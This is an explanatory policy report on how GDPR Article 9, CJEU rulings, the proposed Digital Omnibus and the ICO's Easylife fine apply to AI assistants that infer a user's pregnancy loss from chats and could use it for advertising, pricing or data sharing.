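# Health-data rules in advertising and AI assistants that infer a pregnancy loss

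## A conversation that reveals a pregnancy loss, and five ways to profit from it

Health-data rules in advertising are the laws, regulators' decisions and company policies that limit how businesses may use information about people's health to target adverts. Most of them were developed for records of purchases, web searches, browsing and app use. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Meta AI add another source, because they can make health inferences, which are conclusions drawn from ordinary conversation about a person's health that the person didn't state. These inferences have commercial value, since ChatGPT and Meta AI already connect chats to adverts.

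In this invented example, a woman asks an assistant on Monday how long bleeding usually lasts after "the scan". A few messages later she asks how to return a pram. She never writes "miscarriage". On Thursday she opens a new chat and asks for ideas for a quiet weekend away, without mentioning anything from Monday.

Most people who read her two questions would guess that she has lost a pregnancy. They could be wrong, since bleeding has many causes and people also return prams because a relative bought the same one. But a pregnancy loss is by far the most likely explanation for the two questions together.

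### How an assistant can hold the inference

On Monday the assistant can soften its tone or change its product suggestions even if no database contains the word "miscarriage". A language model works from the text of the current chat each time it composes a reply, so it processes the question about the pram together with the question about bleeding.

A new chat starts blank unless the product has a memory. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes two ways information from Monday's conversation can carry over into Thursday's. ChatGPT can draw on past conversations directly, or it can save a memory, a short note stored separately from the chat. If she deletes Monday's conversation, a memory made from it may remain until she deletes that too. An option labelled "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring a fact up less often but leaves the original in place.

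She also doesn't have to ask ChatGPT to remember anything. OpenAI's 2026 announcement *Dreaming* describes a background process that goes through many chats and maintains a running picture of the user. It also keeps facts current, changing a note about a July trip to Singapore to the past tense once July is over. It could likewise change a note about an expected baby to say that the pregnancy ended.

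Two audits of real accounts suggest that assistants save most memories without being asked. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users who donated their data. ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories unprompted, and 35% of the participants had health information in memory, although OpenAI's documentation said that it trained the system not to store sensitive facts proactively. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied 179,057 conversations from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that 95% of memories were unprompted.

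Zaman and Hoque also found personal health information in 21% of the conversations, though much of it was a person's age or job, given as background to a health question, or notes on diet and exercise. Their category of stigmatised conditions, which includes reproductive health, mental health, sexually transmitted infections and substance use, made up 8.1% of the health disclosures in chats and 4.7% of those in memory. The share in memory was small, but it amounted to 135 entries, so the system did not reliably leave such facts out. Both audits cover ChatGPT's older memory system and used a language model to sort the material, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

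The clues can also be spread over several days. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, built 288 synthetic histories in which a sensitive fact emerges only when someone combines several sessions. In their first example, one session contains an appointment date, another a booking code, and a third a directory entry that links the code to a counselling programme. They then gave a small open-weight model an ordinary task that did not require the sensitive fact, and told it not to volunteer private matters. In 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, the model stated the whole fact in at least two of three attempts. Those rates don't measure what a larger model could infer without disclosing it, but they do show the weakness of screening chats one at a time. If she had asked about the pram on Wednesday, that chat alone would have looked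 like a shopping query.

The inference can also be stored in a topic label. An advert system does not need to read the conversation if another program gives it a short description of her interests. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, users can view and delete the "topics" that help select their adverts. In the example, a label might read "baby products, returns" or "rest and recovery". Either could serve as a proxy, an innocuous signal that stands in for a sensitive fact, and an outsider could not work out from the label how the system arrived at it.

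### The five commercial uses

In the rest of this report, "commercial use" means any use of knowledge about a user to sell, advertise, set a price, keep her as a customer or share data for gain. The example has five such uses, which keep the same numbers throughout.

1. An advert beside Monday's reply. While she reads about bleeding, an advert for a private clinic appears under the answer.
2. An advert on Thursday chosen from Monday's chat. She asks about a weekend away and sees a retreat for people recovering from a loss, or just a spa hotel that the system would not otherwise have picked.
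3. A product or paid upgrade recommended inside the answer. The assistant suggests a named supplement, a counselling app or its own paid plan, in the same voice as the rest of its advice.
4. Passing the signal to others, or adding her to an advertising audience. The maker shares the inference with a partner company, or puts her on a list of people whom advertisers can pay to reach.
5. Timing a price, an offer or a retention prompt to her state. The hotel costs more because she seems unlikely to shop around, or a plea not to cancel her subscription arrives on a bad evening.

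All five are plausible business ideas. Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots*, a 2024 survey of early chatbot advertising, describes sponsored results within the conversation, shown as links or text, as perhaps the most straightforward format. For use 5, *EU law and emotion data* (Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga, 2023) gives the example of a traveller whose momentary anxiety about air fares lets the seller charge more.

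Something similar to use 4 can happen by accident. Suppose that on Thursday she lets the assistant write to the hotel for her. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested five current models on such errands, including booking lodging and arranging meals, for invented users whose stored memories pointed to a sensitive fact such as diabetes or pregnancy. A separate model then tried to guess the fact from the outgoing message alone. When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash named the condition in fewer than 1% of cases. The guesser still inferred it from clues in 25.2%, 16.2% and 16.3% of cases, after the researchers subtracted the guesses it would have got right anyway. For pregnancy, the clues included fully cooked food, alcohol-free drinks and a restroom nearby. A request for a room away from families with babies could similarly reveal the woman's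 pregnancy loss.

The guesser had three guesses, and a case counted as a leak if any of five sampled messages revealed the secret, so a single booking would leak less often than those figures suggest. The assistant in these tests was also trying to be considerate, and nobody was selling anything. The finding still matters for use 4, because a ban on disclosing stated health facts would not cover such clues.

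An assistant that has inferred the loss from Monday's chat could also protect her by withholding baby adverts, which bereaved parents have complained about since at least 2018. This requires the same inference as the five commercial uses, and the assistant would have to store it for months, until after the baby's due date. A blanket ban on the inference would therefore also prevent this protection. Allowing the inference for her benefit, however, would leave a flag on her account that a sales team might one day want to use.

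### What the legal terms mean

The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) defines the basic terms. Personal data is "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", which includes everything she typed on Monday if the chat belongs to her account. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, and the definition lists health as an example. Data concerning health is personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveals something about their health status.

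Health data is special category data under the GDPR, a more protected group that also includes data on religion, political opinion and sexual orientation. Article 9 prohibits processing this data unless an exception applies. The main exception for advertisers is explicit consent, which is a specific, informed and express agreement.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates data protection in the UK. Under its guidance *What is special category data?*, last revised in April 2024, an inference falls under Article 9 if the organisation intends to make it, or intends to treat someone differently because of it, however confident the organisation is. On that reading, a company could store Monday's question about the pram without Article 9 applying, but Article 9 would apply once the company chose an advert on the assumption that the woman had lost a pregnancy. It would apply even if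 the assumption was wrong and she had only asked because she had been given two prams.

The law tends to treat contextual and personalised adverts differently. A contextual advert is based on what is on the page or in the current chat. A personalised advert is based on what the company knows about the person, such as her past chats or browsing. Zard, Goga and colleagues, in *Feedback to the European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 3/2025*, point out that contextual adverts can also reach people with a particular condition. For example, a supplement seller can buy space beside YouTube videos called "Coping with depression" without processing anyone's personal data. The distinction is even less clear in a chat, because a video is the same for every viewer, whereas the "context" on Monday is a woman's own account of her bleeding. Use 1 is a contextual advert, but it draws on material as intimate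 as anything in her profile.

The rules also differ in what they govern. A placement rule governs where an advert may appear. For example, OpenAI makes adverts ineligible to run near sensitive topics, including personal and mental health. A use rule governs which information may influence a commercial decision, wherever the effect appears. The European Union's Digital Services Act contains a use rule that bans online platforms from showing people adverts based on profiling with special category data.

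A placement rule keeps the clinic's advert out of Monday's conversation about bleeding. By itself, it doesn't restrict Thursday's advert, because that conversation is about hotels and contains no sensitive words. A use rule can cover Thursday's advert, but one written only for adverts wouldn't cover the hotel's price. The placement rule's practical advantage is that anyone can test it by typing a health question and looking at the screen.

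### Why distress is harder to classify than a diagnosis

The assistant might infer only that she is sad and worn out, not that she lost a pregnancy. That may be enough for a recommendation inside the answer (use 3) or a well-timed offer (use 5), and the legal status of such an inference is much less clear than that of an inferred pregnancy loss.

Article 9 gives special protection to a closed list of data types, which does not include emotions. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga conclude that data never gets this protection just because it is about emotions. In their analysis, a heart-rate reading counts as health data, but a mood that software detects in someone's writing does not. They describe an internet user who is unknowingly targeted with a video-game advert because she is sad.

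"Never" looks too strong when the feeling amounts to a symptom. The ICO counts any profiling that infers health status as special category processing, and health includes mental health. Article 9 therefore covers a note that a user is "probably depressed", but may not cover one that the user "sounds sad". The same few lines of chat could support either note, and the company chooses which to record.

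The milder label leaves out what the emotion is about. In *Digital Emotion Detection, Privacy, and the Law*, the philosophers Menges and Weber-Guskar (2025) note that emotions have objects, as grief is about a loss, and that detection systems pick up the type of feeling but not its object. They are writing mainly about systems that use cameras to read faces. In a chat, the user herself says what the feeling is about. A record of grief that also mentions a pram and a scan comes close to a medical record, whereas a record of grief alone might be about a dog that died. A company that deleted those details and kept only the grief label would hold less of the data the law protects, but would still have most of what it needs for use 5.

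Assistants do store this kind of material. Dash and colleagues found special category data in 7% of the memories they studied and psychological information in 52%, including an entry about a user's fear of failure. Their psychological group also includes wishes, plans and beliefs, so the 52% is not a measure of distress. Even so, they argue that legal definitions of sensitive data do not adequately describe such entries, and the gap between the two figures supports their argument.

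### Which uses a rule reaches, and who would know

The discussion of each law, enforcement case and company policy below ends with a short paragraph on which of the five uses the rule covers and who could detect a breach.

The second question is easy to neglect. She would notice the clinic's advert on Monday. Thursday's spa hotel advert looks like any other hotel advert, and the explanation attached to it may not give the real reason she was shown it. When Zard and colleagues ran YouTube profiles that had opted out of personalisation, the explanations mentioned only age and general location, although the profiles' search terms had triggered the adverts. A recommendation inside the assistant's answer is even harder to trace. OpenAI warns that the sources listed under a ChatGPT reply may not include everything that shaped it.

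She has almost no evidence of uses 4 and 5, because she cannot see which audience lists she is on or what price a stranger got for the same room. Researchers with paired test accounts might detect a price that changes with the user's mood. An audience list is more likely to be exposed by a regulator who demands the records or an employee who discloses it.

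## GDPR Article 9 and the court rulings on inferred health data

Article 9 of the GDPR is the broadest rule that applies to the woman's chats. It governs "processing", which the regulation defines to include collecting, storing, combining, using and sharing data, so it applies whether the result is an advert, a price or a note in a database. A company that wants to profit from Monday's conversation must either argue that the conversation contains no health data or rely on one of the article's exceptions.

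### The prohibition and its exceptions

Article 9(1) contains the prohibition on processing health data. Article 4(15) defines health data, which must "reveal" something about a person's health status. Recital 35, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the regulation, adds that the definition covers past, current and future health, and information from any source. It lists doctors, hospitals, medical devices and tests only as examples. Information about a miscarriage is therefore health data whether a woman tells a midwife or a chatbot, even if she does so years later.

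Article 9(2) lists ten exceptions. Five are of little use to an assistant's maker because they cover employment and social security law, the members of political or religious bodies, legal claims, public health, and archives and research. The other five are explicit consent, the vital interests of someone who cannot consent, data that the person has "manifestly made public", a substantial public interest set out in law, and health care.

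Article 9's list of exceptions doesn't include two grounds that businesses often use for ordinary data, the performance of a contract and the company's legitimate interests. Both are among the six legal bases in Article 6, which requires one for all processing of personal data. Health data needs both an Article 6 basis and an Article 9 exception. Funding the free version of an assistant through adverts might be a legitimate interest, but that alone wouldn't let the maker use Monday's chat to choose the adverts.

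It makes sense that Article 9 omits legitimate interests and contract as grounds for using sensitive data. With legitimate interests, the company first weighs its own interests against the user's, and she can object only afterwards. With a contract, the company writes the terms, so it could describe personalised adverts as part of the service. Recital 51 states that sensitive data can create significant risks to fundamental rights, so any exceptions should be explicit.

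Explicit consent is the only Article 9 exception an advertiser could realistically use. The user's consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. She could give it by ticking an empty box next to a sentence that names the health data and the purpose. Here the sentence would have to say something like "we will work out facts about your health from your chats and use them to choose adverts". A switch labelled "personalise my adverts" doesn't mention health, and accepting the terms of service is even weaker evidence of consent.

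It is also hard to time the request for consent. If the company asks when she signs up, she may be agreeing months before she becomes pregnant, with little idea of what her consent will cover. If it asks after Monday's chat, it has already made the inference, and asking about pregnancy loss would reveal that to her. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) also ruled in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023) that users must be free to refuse data processing the service doesn't need without giving up the whole service. If necessary, the company can charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent version without that processing.

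A company might argue instead that she made the fact public by typing it. That argument would probably fail under *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, where the court held that the exception applies only if the person intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. Visiting a website doesn't meet that test. Pressing a "like" or "share" button meets it only if the user has chosen settings that let an unlimited number of people see the result. Only the woman and the company can see her chat, so she hasn't made it public.

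Even when someone does make a fact public, other data about it can remain protected. In *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21, 2024), the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems complained that Facebook showed him adverts aimed at gay people, although his profile did not mention his sexual orientation. He had spoken about it at a public panel discussion in 2019. The judges accepted that he might have made his orientation public there, but held that Meta still could not process other data about it, such as data from partner websites and apps, to personalise adverts. Similarly, if the woman later talks about her miscarriage on a podcast, Monday's chat is still protected.

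### When a clue becomes health data

The first of the main rulings on inference, *OT* (C-184/20, 2022), concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. Lithuania published most of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The head of one such body, called OT in the court papers, refused to file a declaration. A partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but it usually indicates the partner's gender and so suggests the official's sexual orientation. The CJEU held that Article 9 covers data that can reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction".

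The judges read Article 9 as covering data that reveals sensitive information indirectly, although its wording offered some support for a narrower reading. The article refers to data "revealing" ethnic origin, politics or religion, but to data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation, and the judges acknowledged that "concerning" seems to require a more direct link. They rejected the narrower reading because the GDPR's definition of data "concerning" health uses the word "reveal", as does recital 35. They also reasoned that leaving out indirect clues would undermine the protection.

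Two years later, in *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), the CJEU (2024) applied this approach to shopping. A German pharmacy sold non-prescription, pharmacy-only medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued, arguing that it was processing health data without its customers' explicit consent. The court held that the names, delivery addresses and product details customers entered were health data, because an order links an identifiable person to a medicine and its usual purpose. Data counts as health data if it is "capable of revealing" someone's health status through collation or deduction.

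The judges held that Article 9 applies whether the information concerns the customer or someone else for whom the customer is buying the medicine. They added, in a passage quoted in Härting's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*, that an order counts as health data even if the medicine is meant for the customer only "with a certain degree of probability". In March 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which had referred the case, applied that ruling and decided against the pharmacy.

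*Lindenapotheke* also repeated the principle from *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* that the Article 9 prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. The maker of an AI assistant therefore cannot defend itself by saying that its model guessed wrongly, or that nobody asked the model to look for miscarriages.

*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* began when Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Meta to stop combining Facebook users' data with data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites and apps unless the users agreed. Some of those outside sites dealt with sensitive subjects, so a record of a visit could reveal something about the visitor. The CJEU also ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data as a block and cannot separate the items at the time of collection, one sensitive item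 brings the whole set under the prohibition.

For an assistant, that block could be the whole conversation, because people mention health facts and ask shopping questions in the same chat. On Monday the woman moved from one to the other within a few messages. A company could try to sort messages as they arrive, but its software would have to read the sensitive ones to recognise them.

*Schrems v Meta* added a limit that applies even when a user has consented. Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, a company may not combine and analyse all the personal data it holds about someone for targeted advertising without limiting how long it uses the data and which types it uses. Even if the woman had consented to every use of her data, the maker couldn't keep Monday's chat in her advertising profile indefinitely.

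### Four messages, from "I miscarried" to "I feel low"

The message "I miscarried" is the simple case because it makes a medical statement about an identifiable person. It would be health data even if the user had written it by mistake or to test the assistant.

The Monday chat is almost as clear under the Court's test. Returning a pram reveals nothing about health by itself, but the question about bleeding after "the scan" suggests medical care. Anyone can deduce the likely loss by combining the two, which is the kind of collation the judges described in *Lindenapotheke*. The possibility that she is returning the pram because she was given two doesn't change the result.

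Under the EU judgments, Article 9 applies as soon as the assistant's maker stores the chat, because the chat can reveal the pregnancy loss. The ICO's test depends on what the company intends, so under that test Article 9 would not apply while the chat is merely in storage. UK courts may consider EU judgments from after 2020 but don't have to follow them.

Suppose a father writes, "Our baby should have been born this week. I can't face going to work." His message contains information about his partner's health as well as his own state of mind. If the company can identify her, for example from his account details and earlier chats, she has the same protection under *Lindenapotheke* as a person for whom someone else buys medicine. Only she could give explicit consent to the use of her data, and she may not know about the conversation.

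He might have less protection if his child had died at the age of six. The GDPR doesn't apply to data about people who have died, and ordinary grief is not an illness. A message about that death could therefore fall outside Article 9 unless it also revealed something about a living person's health. This is odd, because the grief is just as private and as useful to someone selling a retreat.

The last message, "I've been feeling low, find me somewhere quiet for the weekend", is probably not health data on its own. Most people who feel low for a few days have no condition to reveal, and sadness doesn't point to an illness the way buying a medicine with a known use does. If the user had also written over several weeks that she wasn't sleeping or eating, the messages together might well point to depression.

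A message is therefore health data if it supports a conclusion about anyone's health when combined with everything else the company can link to the person. That includes the rest of the user's account, because the company holds it. The judges have not set a minimum probability for the conclusion, so it is unclear exactly how many reported sleepless nights would be enough to support one.

### The case for a narrower test

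Many lawyers think the Court has gone too far. *What is in a name?*, a comment on *OT* by the law firm Bird & Bird, argues that the Court could have read "concerning" more narrowly. On that reading, names such as Max, Alex or Pat are just combinations of letters and don't concern anyone's sexual orientation, even if a reader can guess it from them.

That objection is weaker for health than for sexual orientation because the GDPR's definition of health data includes the word "reveal". The GDPR doesn't define data concerning sexual orientation, so the judges in *OT* had to rely on the definition of health data.

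A more practical objection is that some inferences are too uncertain to count as health data. An earlier version of the ICO's guidance treated an inference as special category data if the organisation could draw it with reasonable certainty, but generally not if it was only an educated guess. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2024), which advised the Court in *Lindenapotheke*, also favoured a narrower approach. Szpunar thought that orders for non-prescription medicines allowed only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions about the buyer's health. For example, people buy painkillers for relatives or to keep in a cupboard.

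The American privacy scholar Daniel Solove goes further in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), arguing that modern inference can turn almost any data into sensitive data, so the category no longer draws a useful distinction. He wants lawmakers to regulate uses of data according to the harm and risk they create. The worry that the category is too broad is reasonable. Gluten-free bread, a stairlift or a wide-fitting shoe can suggest something about a customer's health, and if a shop asked for explicit consent at every such purchase, customers would mainly learn to click "yes".

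The judges reason from the purpose of Article 9. They see any processing of sensitive data as a significant risk to the person, so they don't make protection depend on what the company intended or whether its inference was correct. A wrong inference can also do harm. For example, adverts for miscarriage counselling could frighten a woman who is still pregnant.

The two tests give the same result for most of the commercial uses in the example. A company that labels the woman as bereaved and sells her a retreat has deliberately made an inference and acted on it, so even the ICO's test covers it. The tests differ when nobody makes the inference on purpose. Suppose an advert system learns from millions of chats that people who ask about both bleeding and prams often click on spa hotels. No employee has chosen to target miscarriage, and the system has no label for it. A test of intention could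 miss this case, but the Court's test covers it because the data is capable of revealing the loss. Many recommendation systems work this way, so the broader test seems better for assistants, even though it also covers ordinary purchases such as bread.

The European Commission has also considered a narrower test. A draft of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, would have limited the stronger protection to data that directly reveals a sensitive fact. The draft leaked in November 2025, and the Commission dropped the limit from the proposal it published later that month.

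### Protecting her also requires health data

The broad test covers even a filter that spares the woman baby adverts, because the filter relies on the same inference as the commercial uses. The judges in *Lindenapotheke* said that the prohibition applies whatever the stated purpose of the processing, so the filter needs an exception just as a clinic's advertising list does.

OpenAI's rule against adverts near sensitive topics raises the same difficulty, because software has to recognise a health topic before it can withhold the advert. Even the assistant's reply to her question about bleeding involves health data. Typing the question is at best implied consent, and consent under Article 9 must be explicit.

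Most of the possible exceptions do not fit a filter well. The vital interests exception covers emergencies when someone is physically or legally unable to consent, but a grieving woman can consent. The health care exception requires the involvement of a professional bound by secrecy, and an advertising department is not bound in this way. The substantial public interest exception needs a specific basis in EU or national law. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 has a condition for safeguarding people at risk, but it covers adults only if they have care needs and cannot protect themselves because of those needs.

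A later ruling gives the filter some indirect support. In *Russmedia* (C-492/23, December 2025), an unknown person posted an advert on a Romanian marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. The Court held that the marketplace's operator must identify adverts containing sensitive data before publishing them and check that the advertiser is the person the advert describes. An operator cannot find such adverts without processing the sensitive data in them, so the ruling makes it hard to argue that Article 9 forbids every protective search. But *Russmedia* concerned adverts meant for publication, and the Court did not create a general exception for searches through private chats.

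Explicit consent is the safest basis for a filter, and asking for it is less awkward in this case. The maker could offer a setting labelled "use what I tell you about my health to hide adverts that might upset me". The user could also raise the matter herself by writing, "I lost the pregnancy, please stop showing me baby things." Either way, her consent would cover only the hiding of adverts. The sales team would need separate explicit consent to use the same record later to sell her a retreat.

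The assistant's maker could also avoid inferring a pregnancy loss. It could let every user switch off baby adverts without asking why. The stored choice would reveal little, because people who have grown-up children or never wanted any would use the switch too. Alternatively, the maker could show baby adverts only in chats where someone is asking about baby products. Without an advertising profile built from past chats, an earlier pregnancy could not trigger a baby advert, and the maker would not need a filter. Companies need the filter mainly if they already personalise adverts.

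Neither design would stop the assistant itself from asking how the nursery is coming along. To avoid that, it would have to keep a record of the loss or delete its record of the pregnancy. Both involve health data, but deletion leaves less of it stored.

### The Digital Omnibus and leftover health data

The published version of the Digital Omnibus would add an eleventh exception to Article 9. The Commission's text for the new Article 9(2)(k), quoted by the Council of European Dentists (CED, 2026), would cover processing "in the context of the development and operation of an AI system" or an AI model. A new Article 9(5) would set the conditions.

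Text gathered from the web to train a language model contains information about many people's illnesses, which the developer may neither want nor be able to find. Under the mixed-data rule from *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, one such item could bring a whole collection under the prohibition. To address this, the proposal would create an exception for developers who take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data and remove any they still find. If removal took disproportionate effort, for example because it meant rebuilding the model, the developer would instead have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

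The word "operation" could be read more widely than that, because an assistant that picks an advert during a chat is also an AI system in operation. According to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EU's data protection authorities called in February 2026 for clarity on the scope of the exception.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, then worked on narrowing the exception. Its explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), proposed limiting the exception to "incidental and residual" processing, where the company had not initially intended to process sensitive data. Its draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), went further. Recital 33 of that draft states that the exception should not cover sensitive data collected through prompts while an AI system is in use, or cases where the sensitive data is necessary for the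 purpose of the processing.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the position's exception for sensitive data allows such data in training data only as an incidental leftover, and companies may not collect it on purpose. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties.

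None of this would straightforwardly permit the five commercial uses. A maker that chooses an advert, a price or an audience because of the woman's loss is using the health data for its own purpose instead of deleting it, so the data is no longer a leftover. The May draft would rule out Monday's chat even more directly, because she supplied the information in a prompt. It would not help the protective filter either, since the filter needs the health data to work.

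The duty to delete sensitive data, or to keep it out of outputs, may leave a gap because it begins when the company identifies the data. Suppose a company trains a model on old chats, and the model learns to recommend paid upgrades to people who write as the woman did. The health data would then influence sales without anyone having identified it. A regulator could argue that the company's measures to avoid such data had failed, but it would first have to discover the pattern.

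The more heated dispute concerns another provision, which the Commission numbered Article 88c and the Council now calls Article 88bis. It would state in the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interests when they process personal data to develop or operate AI. In April the Council's presidency, then held by Cyprus, suggested deleting the provision, but it was back by October. The presidency had seen no added value in it because data protection authorities had already confirmed that AI developers could use legitimate interests, and several governments disliked having a rule for one technology in a law meant to be technology-neutral.

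In *AI* (2026), noyb, the privacy group that Schrems founded, calls the result a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argues that the provision would automatically put AI companies' interests above those of users, even for decades-old chats and social media posts. It also argues that the safeguards add nothing, because the duties they refer to already apply to all processing. Cornelißen, by contrast, reads the text as still requiring companies to balance their interests against those of the people concerned, because that test is part of the legal basis the article refers to.

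The dispute matters less for the woman's pregnancy loss than noyb's language suggests, because Article 88bis concerns the legal basis under Article 6, and health data would still need an exception under Article 9. It matters more for the message about feeling low. If a mood is not health data, Article 9 does not protect it, and legitimate interests could be a sufficient legal basis. A maker that timed a subscription offer to a user's low mood could then cite Article 88bis, which was written for the operation of AI. The maker would still have to show that its interest outweighed the user's, which ought to be difficult when the offer relies on the user being sad.

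The Council's position could also affect use 4. Cornelißen reports that it would not treat pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name, as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the person. A partner company that received "user 8841, recent loss" might argue that the GDPR does not apply to it. The maker could not argue this, because it knows who user 8841 is, and passing on the record would still be its own processing of health data. The exemption would not cover the partner either if it could match the code to a person.

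None of these changes is law yet. Talks between the Council, the European Parliament and the Commission can begin only when Parliament has a position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament expects to have one in February 2027, although national leaders had called for agreement on all pending Omnibus packages before the end of 2026, according to a June note (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation*, 2026). The same note records that many governments objected to the lack of an impact assessment, particularly for changes to the GDPR.

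In early October, Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the camps in Parliament as still far apart. Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb lists Germany among the countries that supported it. Until the institutions agree on a text, the existing Article 9 and the Court's broad reading of it still apply.

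### Which of the five uses Article 9 covers

Article 9 prohibits all five uses without explicit consent when they draw on the pregnancy loss. That includes the clinic's advert on Monday (use 1), even though it is contextual, because the context is her own health data. Article 9 doesn't reliably cover a recommendation or a well-timed offer (uses 3 and 5) that draws only on general sadness.

A breach is harder to detect than to define. The woman can ask the company for a copy of her personal data, which should include any conclusions it has recorded about her, but an inference held only as a pattern inside a model may not appear there in a form she could recognise. A data protection authority can demand internal documents and impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under *Lindenapotheke*, national law can also let competitors sue. A rival assistant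 maker that loses advertising business to a company using health data would have a motive to investigate and the expertise to know where to look.

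## Easylife, a retailer fined for guessing illnesses from purchases

On 4 October 2022 the ICO fined Easylife, a British catalogue retailer, £1.35 million for guessing customers' illnesses from their purchases and phoning them to sell remedies. Other retailers had made similar guesses, most famously the American chain Target, which scored customers on how likely they were to be pregnant. Easylife held no medical records, so the ICO had to explain how Article 9 could apply to a list of household purchases.

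### From a jar opener to a telephone call

Easylife's customers ordered online, by post or by telephone, and the company recorded their contact details and purchases in its database. According to the ICO's *Monetary Penalty Notice*, an outside call centre received these records every week. The call centre chose whom to ring based partly on how recently and how often people had ordered, and partly on whether they had bought one of 122 "trigger products" that Easylife had linked to particular health conditions.

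Eighty of the 122 trigger products pointed to arthritis, according to the penalty notice, which is the formal decision. In a press release, the ICO (2022) gave jar openers and dinner trays as examples, but it described 80 trigger products in a catalogue of 122. *Hardly an Easylife*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, gives the same figures as the press release.

Following a script, the caller introduced herself as a health advisor and mentioned the recent order. She asked, "did you order it to help with arthritis", and offered an injury as the other possible reason. She then asked how long the customer had had arthritis, where it was and how it affected them, before suggesting joint patches containing glucosamine, a supplement sellers promote for arthritis. Other scripts were for selling cannabidiol and magnetic patches.

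Between August 2019 and August 2020, Easylife gave data on 428,531 people to the call centre. The selection narrowed these to 145,400, whom the callers tried to reach 257,490 times. The ICO counted all 145,400 as profiled, which may be slightly too many, since Easylife said some of the calls were to sell face masks.

### The "not stored" and "only statistical" defences

Easylife told the ICO that it stored only transactions against each customer, not inferred health data. That may well have been true. The list of trigger products linked a jar opener to arthritis, and a customer's supposed condition emerged only when someone compared her order with the list. The ICO still found that Easylife had processed health data, because the company had used its guess about her condition to decide which products to market to her.

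An assistant's maker could raise the same defence about Monday's chat, since its database might contain only the conversation and no entry for "miscarriage". But if the system infers the loss again on Thursday and uses it to pick a spa hotel, the maker is in the same position as Easylife was with its list.

Easylife also argued that it sold lifestyle products and made no inferences about health, but the scripts made that hard to believe. The ICO said Easylife was handling health data "irrespective of the level of statistical confidence" it had in its guesses. That reasoning would also apply to a company that admitted guessing but argued that its guesses were only statistical, since plenty of people with healthy hands buy jar openers.

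That phrase came from the ICO's guidance. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO publishes new guidance on special category data*, the version then in use did not exempt educated guesses if an organisation processed data in order to make them. Easylife had drawn up its list for that purpose.

There are good reasons to think Easylife broke the law by using its guesses about customers' health. A shop has to record the sale of a jar opener to deliver it, so if holding that record were illegal, almost every shop would be breaking the law. If the breach depended on the guesses being right, the ICO would have had to find out which of the 145,400 people had arthritis, and each wrong guess would have strengthened Easylife's defence, even though customers without arthritis also got calls from strangers asking about their joints.

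The ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?*, draft guidance updated in March 2026, says data protection law applies when a company links a group, such as people who ask about bleeding and prams, to a specific person. The law covers both training the model on people's data and applying the result to someone new. It can therefore still apply to a maker who might also argue that its system predicts only how groups behave, for instance that these people tend to click on spa hotels. The guidance mainly concerns automated decisions with significant effects, and an advert often isn't one, but its rule on inferences matches the ICO's general rule.

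### An assessment written for a different campaign

Easylife's legal basis was legitimate interests, which cannot justify the use of health data on its own. The company had a legitimate interests assessment, in which an organisation weighs its interests against those of the people affected, but had written it for marketing without profiling. The assessment consisted of 15 questions about Easylife's cards and clubs in general.

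Easylife had answered "No these are generic offers available for all customers" to the question of whether the processing would involve special category data. It had also answered that customers would expect their data to be used in this way, because its privacy policy told them. The ICO concluded that accurate answers would have revealed the breach. It called the breach negligent because Easylife seemed not to know that it was handling health data, and criticised the company for never carrying out a data protection impact assessment.

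As a fallback, Easylife argued that its customers had consented. Its privacy policy mentioned products "that might be of interest to you", and a former employee had advised that this wording was enough. The ICO replied that no customer would have understood it to mean that Easylife would infer their illnesses and then phone them about those illnesses. To run the campaign lawfully, Easylife needed explicit consent to the profiling.

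As a remedy, Easylife offered to call customers about health products whether or not they had bought a trigger product. Offering joint patches to everyone doesn't require guessing who has joint problems. The same remedy would work for assistants, which could show every user the same hotel.

### Invisible processing and the missing complaints

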